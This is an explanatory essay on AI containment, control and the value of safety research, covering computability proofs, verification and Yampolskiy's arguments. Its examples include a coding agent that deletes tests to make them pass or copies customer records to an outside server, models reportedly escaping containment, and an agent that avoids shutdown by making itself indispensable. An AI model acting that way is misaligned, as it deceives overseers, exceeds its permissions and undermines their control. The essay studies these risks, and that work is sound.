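# Can advanced AI be contained, and what does the answer mean for the value of safety research?

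## What does it mean to contain an AI system, and why does it bear on research funding?

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, regardless of what it would do if given the chance. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long run untrusted software inside closed-off environments. For years, philosophers and a few computer scientists considered whether such an environment could hold a very capable AI system. The question became practical in 2026, when leading models reportedly broke containment during testing and hacked into real companies (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Opinions differ widely on what this means for the future. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for two decades, told TVW that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if people built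 it with current methods. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about a few owners controlling everyone's information.

Governments, companies and charities fund safety research, which is technical work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes the field broadly as the science and tools for specifying, testing and evaluating AI systems, and includes fairness and privacy. The work relevant to containment is narrower. It aims to confine AI systems, oversee them, or give them goals that make confinement unnecessary. The value of that work depends partly on whether containment can succeed.

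### A coding agent on a company network

Suppose a firm runs a coding agent on its network. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions. This one can read and edit the firm's source code, run tests and search the web. One evening, an engineer asks it to make a failing set of tests pass. By morning it may have fixed the fault, but it may also have deleted the tests, or copied customer records to an outside server because the tools there ran faster.

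The firm can run the agent on a sealed machine, with no internet connection and no password to the customer database, so that it could not do the damage. This approach is called containment, and it does not depend on the agent's goals. Alternatively, the firm can pursue alignment by looking for an agent whose training has given it goals that fit what people want, so that it would leave the customer records alone even if it had the password. "Goals" and "wants" are shorthand for the results a system consistently works to bring about; neither word implies an inner life. Both approaches serve control, which is people's ability to set, limit, correct and stop what a system does.

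The standard version of this division comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which separates capability control from motivation selection. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines capability control as restricting what an AI can do. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main kinds of capability control, and each has a counterpart in the firm's server room.

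Boxing means minimising the system's contact with the outside world, as with the sealed machine. But a useful system needs some contact, if only through the code that the engineer reads and installs, and small channels are hard to close. Stunting means making the system less able or less informed, for instance by choosing a weaker model. It is hard to stunt a system enough to remove the danger while keeping it useful, and a strong system may infer a lot from little information. Tripwires are hidden tests that shut the system down if it fails them. For example, the firm plants a fake customer file, and the agent stops running if it opens the file. Incentive methods make it in the system's interest to cooperate. The economist Robin Hanson would rely on these most. He argues that people trust their neighbours because shared institutions keep the peace, and that AIs could live under the same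 institutions whatever their values.

Incentives fit awkwardly in Bostrom's first group because a reward influences a system only if it bears on the system's goals. A physical barrier stops any system too weak to break through it, whatever its goals. Containment in the strict sense therefore covers boxing, stunting and tripwires, but not incentives.

The methods of motivation selection listed in EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* are more varied. Designers might write down the desired rules or values directly, or give the system only modest, limited goals (Bostrom's "domesticity"). They might specify a procedure by which the system works out what people would want on reflection. Or they might start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. For the firm, these are mostly questions for whoever trained the agent, which is one reason buyers of AI systems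 think about containment while builders also have to think about alignment.

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) restates the division as two premises of a worry: superintelligent agents might have the option of permanently disempowering humanity, and they might be motivated to take it. Containment is meant to make the first premise false, and alignment the second. He asks his audience to consider the two separately, since someone may find the first far-fetched and still grant that, if it were true, everything would depend on the agents' motivations.

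Bostrom argues, according to a summary by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), that either kind of method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system might have such a decisive advantage that nobody could constrain it. Even if boxing, stunting and tripwires work, they may only stall a superintelligence, as *Superintelligence 13* notes, leaving it unused in its box until a less careful developer builds another without one. Like slowing research down, they give people time to find something better. The same guide says this view may be too gloomy, since a contained system might be nearly as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

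### Control as setting and getting goals

Most writers on loss of control never define control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose that it is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably, which they shorten to "set and get goals".

Each qualification excludes some cases. Being unable to travel faster than light is not a lack of control, because the goal is unattainable. A lottery winner did not control winning, because the result was luck. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. The meaning of "reliably" is deliberately left open, because it depends on who sets the goal and on the setting. An engineer may require equipment to run properly 95% of the time, while a traveller may ask only to arrive, barring extraordinary circumstances.

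Chin and colleagues then give four conditions for being in control, and the firm with its coding agent can fail any of them:

- It must be able to set goals and to change them. A firm that has promised its customers a product on the strength of what it imagines the agent can do has set a goal it cannot meet.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the agent's reports are wrong, or nobody reads them, the loop is broken at its first step.
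- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, a property that cybernetics calls requisite variety. Ten reviewers cannot check ten thousand proposed changes a day, even if every change is well meant.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. An agent that makes tests pass by deleting them has met its own target at the expense of the firm's.

Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. An engineer may lose control of one program while the firm keeps control of its product. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, Chin and colleagues mention agents that were not superintelligent but accidentally shut down parts of Amazon's cloud service while working on its code, which affected communications around the world.

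Under this definition, containment and control are separate. A firm could seal its agent perfectly and still lose control of its software if its programmers came to rely on the agent and forgot how the code worked. Conversely, Chin and colleagues hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems at all. The definition is so broad that loss of control becomes a very ordinary event, and they accept that the potential for it has existed for a long time. Someone worried about extinction will want a narrower concept, which is why the argument over research funding mostly concerns control over what AI systems themselves do. Even in that narrower sense, if control requires reliability, and people choose how much reliability a purpose demands, then being in control doesn't require a guarantee.

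### What "can it be contained?" runs together

The firm's head of security would probably say that the coding agent can be contained, while a computer scientist may well say that advanced AI cannot. Both can be right, because there are at least four parts of the question that they may understand differently.

Claims of containment differ in their standard of proof. Total containment guarantees that a system will never cause the harm in question, while practical containment keeps the chance of serious harm acceptably low for a stated time. The head of security has only practical containment in mind, since no part of her network comes with a guarantee. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled, which does not rule out partial control. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from Microsoft AI, one of the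 companies trying to build such systems, likewise says that no developer or safety researcher has a reassuring answer to how safety could be guaranteed. A system can still be quite safe in practice without a guarantee. How safe depends on how much harm a single failure would do, and some failures, such as a leaked file, are ones a firm can survive.

How long containment must last also matters. Microsoft AI holds that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". If, for illustration, a contained system has a 1% chance of breaking out each year, independent of other years, the chance that it never breaks out is about 90% over a decade and 37% over a century. A yearly risk that is tolerable for a temporary measure can therefore be far too high for a permanent one.

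The same calculation applies across systems. If a thousand firms each run an agent with a 0.1% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach within the year is about 63%, assuming all the firms are equally careful. The essay from Microsoft AI extends the duty of containment to every laboratory, start-up and government, and then turns to bad actors and "crazy garage tinkerers". A political scientist commenting under *Superintelligence 13* complained that such discussions use the word "we" as though rival states and competing security agencies would all take the same precautions. Containing one system is mainly an engineering problem, and solving it would not solve the mainly political problem of containing every system that anyone builds.

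People also mean different systems when they talk about containment. The head of security is thinking of the agent she has, while Yampolskiy is thinking of artificial general intelligence and whatever comes after it. These systems differ in their capability gap, which is how much more able a system is than the people or systems that oversee it. Companies are trying to build something between the two. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every interface open to a human working remotely, including internet access. The same model running on a sealed machine would not meet that definition.

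People disagree about how soon the gap will widen. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two, once AI systems automate AI research. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. If he is right about the pace, an answer that holds for this year's coding agent may not hold for long.

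### The dilemma for research funding

Funders pay for safety research to raise the chance that the world gets through the arrival of advanced AI without catastrophe. Let *p* be that chance without the research and *q* the chance with it. The research is worth (*q* − *p*) multiplied by whatever is at stake. If AI systems stay weak enough to contain, ordinary precautions are sufficient, so *p* is already close to 1 and *q* cannot be much higher. If they become too strong to contain, nothing works, so *q* is close to 0 and *p* cannot be much lower. The difference is tiny in both cases, so the research is worth little and a funder does not need to find out which case holds.

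The two halves of this reconstruction come from people who mostly disagree with one another, and few of them would accept all of it.

The more comfortable side of the dilemma is the view that familiar means will be enough to control AI. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly as calling the matter "an engineering problem". He argues that if AIs make decisions society dislikes, people will change the algorithms, as they correct other machines. Kelly wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That would be hard to maintain after 2026, but his argument requires only that people can go on correcting AIs. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, named for the habit of quoting one's personal probability of an AI catastrophe, offers a recent version of this view. It disclaims any expertise in AI and draws on experience of disputes over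 nuclear power and climate, where new risks usually turned out to resemble old ones and plausible remedies were closer at hand than either side supposed. It still holds that developers and governments must deal with the real risks.

The despairing view has more advocates. *The Control Problem*, subtitled "Unsolved or Unsolvable?", compares work on making general AI safe with the search for perpetual motion, where decades of failure may mean that people need more time or that the task is impossible. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small, so solutions that work only with some probability are inadequate, and efforts at "safer AI" amount to permission to keep building. The essay relies on the expectation that general AI will turn into superintelligence "essentially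 overnight", and it suggested that this might already have begun at OpenAI in late 2023. Progress since then has been very fast, but it has come in steps that outsiders could follow, and the case against probabilistic safety is weaker if there is time to find the holes and close them.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are more careful. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. Because their claim is about the present state of knowledge, it leaves room for research to succeed eventually, though perhaps not in time.

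The closest match to the complete dilemma is an entry in the *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a catalogue on a personal wiki. It records the view that extra effort is pointless because things will very likely go right if the optimists' picture of AI is correct and almost surely fail if the pessimists' is. The only argument on the list that the compiler finds not totally weak is a different one, that the money might have a better use. The entry also differs from the containment version because only one of the two pictures can be right, whereas weak and strong systems can both exist, one after the other. The firm's coding agent may be weak enough to contain today and its successor too strong to contain in a few years, with some time in between.

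The algebra is sound, so whether the dilemma holds depends on its assumptions about the world. The first is that some systems cannot be contained. The most ambitious support for this is a proof from the theory of computation, but there are other kinds of argument. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, suspect that the problem of predicting what a more intelligent system will do may be unsolvable. The dilemma also assumes that intelligence can make up for missing access, so that a clever enough system on a sealed machine would still achieve its goals. Finally, it assumes that overseers fall behind as the systems they watch improve.

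The claim that weak systems make safety research unnecessary also rests on two assumptions. The first is that people will settle for weak systems, which depends on whether a system limited enough to control can still do important work. The second is that these systems will be contained in practice as well as in principle, and the incidents of 2026 are relevant to that assumption.

The dilemma also makes assumptions about the calculation. It leaves out the case where containment is possible but hard, in which *p* might be low and *q* much higher. It assumes that research can't be worth less than zero, although Cappelen and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that under certain assumptions safety efforts have negative expected utility, because they let systems grow more powerful before failing. And it treats safety research as a single thing to fund or not, when the same money could go to stronger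 boxes, to better-aligned agents, or to finding out which of the two will be needed.

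## Does the theory of computation prove that containment is impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues mathematically that total containment of AI is impossible because of limits on computation itself. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2016 and drew wide press coverage after a journal published it. Its short proof builds on two older results about computer programs in general.

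### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to a positive number until the number turns negative never does. These two are easy to tell apart, but the halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop.

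In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure existed, called Halt. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that takes the text of a program, uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary receives its own text, it runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and it stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so a procedure that is always right cannot exist.

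Running the program and waiting does not solve this problem. If the program stops, we have our answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything else a program might do. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem covers what a program does, such as whether it correctly identifies prime numbers, but not features of its text, such as its length, which a procedure can easily check. Safety depends on what a program does, so the theorem applies to it.

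### From stopping to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always returns a correct answer about whether running *R* on *D* would hurt people. They leave open what counts as harm, and assume only that the machine's language contains at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that hurts people and finishes in finite time.

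This definition of containment requires more than limiting what a system can reach. A completely sealed machine would not meet it, because the seal blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out HarmHumans().
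3. Because *T* runs in isolation, it cannot hurt anyone itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs for ever, since it never gets to its second line.
4. Apply the harm checker to HaltHarm. Its verdict on harm is also a correct answer to whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. *T* and *I* could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the perfect harm checker does not exist.

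So far this is a theorem about software in general. The proof doesn't depend on how serious the harm is or how intelligent the program is. If we replace HarmHumans() with "print the letter Q", the same steps prove that no checker can tell which programs will print a Q.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program, much as an ordinary computer can. They also assume that the state of the world might present it with any program. Even a checker designed for this one machine would then have to handle every program the machine might run. They conclude that no single algorithm solves the containment problem in every instance.

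They also use Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can detect superintelligence in every program, since some programs would display it and others would not. People might therefore not know when a superintelligence had arrived. Like the first result, this rules out a universal test but not judgments about particular systems. If a system repeatedly solves problems that had defeated the best human specialists, people can recognise its ability. It is much harder to be sure that a system lacks such ability, because no finite number of poor results can prove that the ability is missing.

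### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks of publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers work with particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and programmers can instead put effort into writing code that other people can check. CSER points out that specialists have formally verified an operating system, which means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement.

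Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs powerful sensors, a general programming language and the whole world as its input. If it may also run arbitrary programs, then studying this particular machine amounts to studying arbitrary programs.

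CSER replies that designers could build the AI not to run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran any program it came across would hardly be superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as Turing observed, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out.

The reply is logically sound, since a machine that could run any program need not run every program. But it fits current practice less well than it did in 2021. The firm's coding agent from the earlier example writes and runs new programs all day, and nobody could list them beforehand. The firm can still run them on a machine with no route to the customer database, where the harmful operation is unavailable, so it doesn't have to predict what each one will do. The proof assumes that HarmHumans() is in the machine's language, and boxing is an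 attempt to remove it. That attempt may well fail with a superintelligence that might do harm merely through what it tells its users, but it would fail because of facts about people and machines, which the theory of computation does not cover.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to convey how hard the problem is. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify them. When the article appeared, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five internal states, which are far smaller than any AI system. An online collaboration solved the five-state case in 2024, so particular cases can be solved, but the effort rises steeply with size. CSER also concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

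### A checker that rejects what it cannot prove

Suppose the firm checks every program its agent writes before running it, and the only rule is never to delete the customer database. The checker spends up to a minute looking for a proof that the program obeys the rule. The firm runs the program only if the checker finds a proof, so it may reject programs that do obey the rule.

A program that sorts invoices and contains no delete instruction passes at once. Another program contains the instruction but would carry it out only if it found a whole number that is both even and odd, so it is also safe. A crude checker that only scans for the word "delete" rejects this program, while one that can reason about arithmetic approves it. A harder case, adapted here to the firm, comes from Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). The program goes through the even numbers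 from 4 upwards and deletes the database if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so any checker that approves only programs it can prove safe has to reject this one.

If its rules of proof are sound, a checker of this kind never accepts a program that breaks the rule. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that people could relax the problem, and say that the best case is then an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The example shows that all the errors can be refusals of safe and perhaps useful programs.

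Improving a sound checker can let it certify more safe programs, but never all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that for every sound checker, one can write a safe program, not much longer than the checker itself, that the checker will not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. A sound checker never issues that certificate, because doing so would make the program unsafe. The program therefore never does the forbidden thing, so it is safe even though the checker rejects it.

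Engineers already use tests that reject some safe programs in order to keep out unsafe ones. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core only after a verifier has proved them safe. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs such tests reject, using complete sets of toy machines. The simplest test, which accepts a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, accepted no unsafe machines. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Better methods reject far fewer safe programs. Sound methods certified for safety 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language.

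Programs that defeat checking altogether seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could establish. This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about an AI system that writes code to get past the checker, because such code is not a random sample and the proofs describe exactly that kind of opponent.

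### Could a large neural network pass?

The same checker could be applied to the AI model itself, where the halting problem is not the obstacle. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and so always stops. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. This is impossible in practice, because even a 100-character message, at 8 bits per character, allows more than 10²⁴⁰ possibilities. Melo and colleagues suggest examining whole regions of similar inputs at a time, which would shorten the job, but they do not demonstrate this on a large language model.

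Even with unlimited time, the checker would need a precise test of which outputs are acceptable. Some tests are easy to write. If a network is supposed to output a probability, its designers can add a final step that forces every output to lie between 0 and 1. The proof then takes one line, because it depends only on the added step. Melo and colleagues generalise this method by adding a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so that the combined system always passes the test. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the checking program. Nobody has a formula for "harms people" that a program could apply to a page of computer code or advice.

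A checker that rejects what it cannot prove would therefore reject today's large models if the requirement were anything like "does no harm". Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, accept this and instead verify the software through which an agent acts. They hold that no one can formally verify the learned behaviour on which existing safety methods rely, but this software is conventional code. They assume the model might choose any action from a fixed menu at any moment, and prove that the software passes on only the permitted ones. They did this for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, and a computer checked the proof.

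The proof does not depend on the model's goals or intelligence, so this is containment in the strict sense. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule it out, because nobody has to predict what the model will do. The guarantee holds only if every effect on the outside world passes through the verified software. It does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. It also does not cover what the permitted outputs mean. The firm could have a proof that its agent never sends a file to an unapproved address through the framework, and still install harmful code that the agent wrote and an engineer approved.

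### Systems built to halt, and proofs that go further

The journal version of Melo and colleagues' paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They propose building AI systems from components with proven properties and ensuring that the whole system always halts. An agent breaks this guarantee because it calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, but a counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. They note that halting does not ensure alignment, but makes it possible in principle to compute whether a system is aligned.

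Pérez-Acle considers how long that computation would take for programs with a time limit. He constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers before the limit is wrong about that program, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take nearly the whole time limit. In the worst cases, then, running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden act if the program attempts it takes the firm about as long as using the fastest checker that is always right.

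Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. One fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in any reasonable time, but no algorithm can certify a system across all possible finite hardware configurations. There is also no algorithm that can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after modifying itself, if the modifications are of a kind that can make safe systems unsafe. The paper derives this last result by applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certification.

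CSER's distinction applies here as well. A developer needs only a rule that no new version runs until it has passed a check, not a method that works for every conceivable modification. A conservative checker can enforce that rule by refusing any version it cannot verify. Improvement would be slower, possibly much slower. Gumbau Mezquita would deny that a system under such a rule was general AI, but that follows from defining generality to include open-ended self-modification. The paper also states that its result does not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

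In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, claims to prove that some harmful requests will get past any finite set of guardrails that a company places around a chatbot. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any fixed set of rules leaves some mathematical truths unproved. But the unprovable truths in Vassilev's proof have the form "every program that outputs this request is longer than *n*". They describe how far the request can be compressed, not whether it breaks the company's policy, and a guardrail can block a request without determining how compressible it is. A guardrail that blocked every request would be useless, but nothing would get past it, so the conclusion cannot hold for all guardrails as stated. It may still hold for useful ones, and Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating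 the rules is sensible with or without the theorem.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses results from Gödel and Turing to make a broader claim, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. This claim is also open to CSER's objection, because a class of programs can be undecidable as a whole while many of its members are easy to predict.

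### What the proof leaves open

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the impossibility as settled. Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI system will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and gives five reasons why this is unattainable. One is the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, and some of the others draw on Yampolskiy's wider case against controllability. Haider would therefore give up on perfect containment and put the computing power, time and money into managing risk by monitoring systems as they run, keeping people in a position to intervene, and using formal verification where it helps. This is good advice even for someone who thinks the theorem proves much less than its paper's title suggests, because hardly any engineering meets Haider's standard of complete control. But it assumes that the remaining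 risk can be reduced to a tolerable level. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt whether people's everyday confidence in the unproven software on their phones would carry over to a superintelligence, and they say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

The theorem rules out a perfect test that sorts all programs into harmful and harmless, so a funder should turn down any project that promises one. It does not rule out proofs about particular systems, checkers whose only mistake is to reject some harmless programs, or barriers that work without predicting what the system inside will do. It also sets no minimum for the risk that remains. In the funding dilemma, then, the theorem does not force *q*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the help of research, to zero. That chance could still be close to zero if large networks stay impossible to check and capable systems get around every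 barrier, but establishing that would take evidence about real systems.

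## Do other arguments show that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Writers who think that nobody can control advanced AI usually combine computability theory with arguments about what control means, how long it would have to last, how fast machines think and what machines need from their surroundings. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has assembled the largest collection of these arguments.

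### The car that is asked to stop

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in charge while still benefiting from a superior intelligence. He doubts that any form of control achieves both, and illustrates different forms of control with the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
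- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It drives to the gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, and that neither choice gives them both control and safety. If they keep it, they may give foolish or malicious orders, and the explicitly controlled car is dangerous because it does what it is told. If they hand it over, they depend on whatever the machine decides, like the passenger in the delegated car, who has no say at all.

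The car that pulls onto the hard shoulder does not fit this dilemma very well. It stops because the passenger asked, in a place where nobody is likely to die, and the passenger could presumably tell it to drive on. Taxi drivers use the same discretion, and their passengers do not usually feel that they have lost control. The dilemma is more troubling when the passenger cannot tell whether the car has chosen a safe place, because nothing then checks the car's choice. Malicious orders are a problem with ordinary cars too, and a reason to be careful about who gives the orders.

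Yampolskiy also warns that orders can be paradoxical, as with the order "Disobey!" An AI can obey this order only by disobeying it, so no AI can obey every possible order. But a soldier could not obey "Disobey!" either, and nobody concludes that armies are uncontrollable. Chin and colleagues define control as setting and getting goals, and their definition covers only goals that someone could plausibly attain.

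The paradox also disappears if the orders are limited to a fixed list. *Human Control* (2023) develops a formal definition for a single order, to shut down. It requires an obedient agent, which shuts down with probability 1 if asked, and a vigilant person, who asks whenever shutdown is needed. These conditions are consistent, but they may not be enough. An agent could meet both and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person would then have good reason not to ask.

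### Who has to prove what

According to Yampolskiy, all safety research assumes the control problem can be solved, and nobody has rigorously shown that it can. He says computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest resources in it. A funder who followed this rule would want a proof of solvability before paying for anything else.

Computer scientists are less strict than this suggests. Most encryption on the internet depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. Investigating whether control is possible is also safety research, so the rule would change the order in which a funder paid for research but wouldn't show that the whole field was a waste of money.

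Yampolskiy quotes two people who disagree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is very pessimistic about the outcome, but he points out that calling the problem unsolvable is a claim about every possible approach, which a single counterexample would refute. Paul Christiano says that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem or prove it impossible within ten years, so early failures are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable. He adds that a proof of impossibility would itself be useful, because people could more easily agree not to build dangerous systems. If he is right, research can raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it shows that control is impossible.

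Some writers would put the burden of proof on those who think advanced AI can be controlled. *Designing for perpetual control*, a post on the EA Forum, dismisses as a nitpick the reply that nobody can be 100% certain control is impossible. It argues that humanity should not be staked on the hope that a law of physics turns out to be false. This would be fair if a law of physics ruled out control. But nobody has ever tested a law that advanced AI cannot be controlled, unlike the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested in countless experiments.

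Yampolskiy's demand for proof seems much stronger when directed at the people who build superintelligence than at safety researchers. If control turns out to be impossible, the builders will have endangered everyone. The harm from safety research would be limited to wasted grant money, unless the research made matters worse.

### Perpetual safety machines

Yampolskiy's best-known comparison is between permanent safety and perpetual motion. He made it on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the programme's arguments about AI risk into separate premises. Yampolskiy's comes out roughly as follows:

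1. Perpetual motion machines are impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence would be a perpetual safety machine.
2. AI systems will go on improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malicious people.
3. An existential failure allows no second chance, whereas people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity.
4. Guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
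5. Nobody has ever done this with complex software.
6. Formal verification never reaches complete certainty, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code out in the world, where no guarantee covers them.

The conclusion is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Yampolskiy did not state the fifth premise. The models added it because the argument seemed incomplete without it. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the premises are true.

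One can accept this conclusion and still think that people can control AI well enough, because it is only about whether control can be guaranteed. To show otherwise, Yampolskiy needs the claim in his 2022 paper that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". By that standard a world without AI is not safe either, since it faces some chance of nuclear war or a terrible pandemic every year. Every option carries some risk of this kind, so people have to compare the risks.

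The fourth premise is the weakest. Yampolskiy's case depends on equating safety with a complete absence of bugs, though it would lose little without the analogy to perpetual motion, which is only an illustration. Airliners fly safely on software that contains errors, because their designers try to make sure that no single error is fatal. Permanent safety requires only that no fatal error ever occurs, and the fact that all complex software has bugs does not show that this is impossible. Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence, unlike an airliner, might find and use every flaw in its own software. That is a serious answer, but it replaces a general truth about software with a prediction about what a particular kind of system would be able and inclined to do.

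The sixth premise also assumes that the system can reach the outside world, which containment is meant to prevent. Without that access, the system could not store its code there.

### Does a small risk always add up?

The best thing in the argument is the idea that a small yearly risk adds up, as in the earlier example of a contained system with a 1% chance of breaking out each year. Let *h*ₜ be the chance that control fails fatally in year *t*, if it has held until then. The chance of a fatal failure at some point in the first *n* years is

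1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

With the steady 1% yearly risk in that example, this comes to about 63% over a century and approaches 100% over longer periods. Suppose instead that the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%, so control has about a 98% chance of lasting forever, even though it is imperfect every year.

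A falling annual risk does not always prevent eventual failure. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, failure is eventually certain, but the chance that it has happened is only about 5% after a century and 13% after a million years. If the risk instead doubles every year from 1%, failure is more likely than not within six years.

So failure is inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't fall or falls too slowly. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that an impossibility proof would have to rule out "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". None of the six premises rules this out.

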